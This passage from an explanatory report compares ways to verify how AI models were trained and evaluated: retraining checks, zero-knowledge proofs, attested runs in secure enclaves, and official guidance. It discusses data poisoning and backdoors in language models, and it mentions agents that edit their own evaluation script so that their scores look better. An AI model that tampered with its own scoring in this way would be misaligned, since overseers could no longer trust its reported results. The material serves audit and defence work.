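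The verifier checks the stretches it doesn't retrain with a test that needs less computation. Right after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well. The verifier samples 1% of the data that the developer listed for each stretch and looks for this effect, which is absent if the developer never used the data. The developer also has to compute the random seed that sets the order of the data from hashes of the data. Changing one item therefore changes the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent a false dataset that fits the finished model. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any retraining.

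In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, retraining exposed a stretch of training to which the developer had secretly added 5% of GitHub code. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It would also fail against the 250 poisoned documents, because an honest developer would list them with the rest and the tests would correctly confirm that the model had trained on them.

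The method also requires the developer to disclose its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a hidden dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. An auditor of the classifier could ask how many reviews mention a certain brand and are labeled "positive".

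The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving. Checking a proof takes seconds at most.

Proving something about the finished model takes less computation than proving something about its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test items, then proves the model's score on them. Despite the paper's title, the proof doesn't cover which data the model trained on. For a 512-token input, proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13B model. If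 each of 1,000 test reviews needed its own proof, proving those operations for the 13B model would take about 36 hours.

Controlling the order of events helps even without cryptography. If the team records the classifier's hash before anyone selects the test reviews, the classifier can't have memorized that selection. A backdoor would still go unnoticed unless the selected reviews happened to contain its trigger.

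### Evaluation in protected hardware

To prove to outsiders that it ran an evaluation as described, a team can run it in a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer whose memory the processor isolates and encrypts, so even the machine's operator can't read or change the program inside. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report also includes a value that the person checking it has just chosen, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

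*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for auditing models, built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test data and scoring code, so neither sees the other's files. The model and scoring code run in a sandbox inside the enclave, which is meant to stop malicious code in either from interfering with the measurements. The enclave then publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, data and code to the result.

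For the classifier, this statement would expose a swapped model, an edited test file or a replayed score, because one of the hashes would not match. It would not expose a scoring rule that drops missing answers if the approved code contained that rule, so the attestation would be valid and the result would still be 87.2%.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights, because the enclave had little memory and no graphics processor:

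| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit weights | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running on the same kind of processor outside one, and about 48 times as much as running on a graphics processor. An evaluation of 1,000 reviews with 200 tokens each would cost less than $12 in the enclave but take about 30 hours, compared with 17 minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. The lower accuracy comes mainly from using a smaller, 4-bit version of the model, so the attested score applies to that version and not to the original.

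Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on this kind of protection. Larger models are a further problem because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out, advanced models run on many chips, and a trusted report from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. A team that only wants to check its own agent has little need for this. A separate scoring machine is much cheaper, and even the evaluator locking that Atinafu and Cohen tested lengthened episodes by at most 31%.

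### What official guidance would have changed

*AI Data Security* covers datasets much better than the rest of the workspace, as a comparison with the earlier cases and examples shows.

| Case | Relevant advice from the NSA and its partners | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image datasets | Publish a hash for each file and discard files that don't match | Catches replaced images, but also discards many harmless ones |
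| Timed edits to Wikipedia | Copy articles in random order, or delay publication for review | Stops most edits that a reviewer would recognize |
| 250 documents in a web crawl | Trust only what many sites repeat, or avoid crawled data | Little, if the attacker posts on many sites |
| Flipped labels in the tokenized cache | Sign every revision and abort training if the check fails | Stops the run, if the team treats the cache as data |
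| Ultralytics and TanStack | Secure the training pipeline | Little, because the advice is too general to identify a shared build cache |
| Malicious pickle files | Ask a model's developer for assurances about it | Steers a careful team away from an anonymous upload |
| HDF5 files at Hugging Face | Verify a dataset before accepting it | Depends on whether the check looks for references to other files |
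| Agents that edit the evaluation script | Keep training and test data separate | None, because the advice doesn't cover scoring code |

The agencies acknowledge that crawled web pages have no original version to which anyone could attach a hash, and they advise organizations that can't examine such data not to use it. The advice is consistent, but a developer of large language models could hardly follow it.

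Two of their recommendations fit poorly with later evidence. The first is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The 250-document experiment suggests that this does little against a backdoor, though it may help against general damage and planted opinions.

The agencies also suggest that a sudden, large change in a model's performance is a sign of an attack, while a slow decline is a sign of natural change in the data. This could mislead a team looking for a backdoor, since the poisoned Pythia model in the same study showed no noticeable change on standard benchmarks.

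Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. These systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The article does not specify which measures to use, so a developer could satisfy it with signed manifests and rebuilds or with something weaker.

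Article 15 would have applied to few of the cases here, since neither a compromised software library nor an internal test of hacking agents is a high-risk system on the market. Its requirement to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics behind it could be more useful, because a developer that had to state how it counts missing answers couldn't present 87.2% and 82.0% as the same measurement. But its security requirement concerns unauthorized third parties. An agent that edits its own evaluation script isn't a third party, and in most workspaces it has permission to edit the file.
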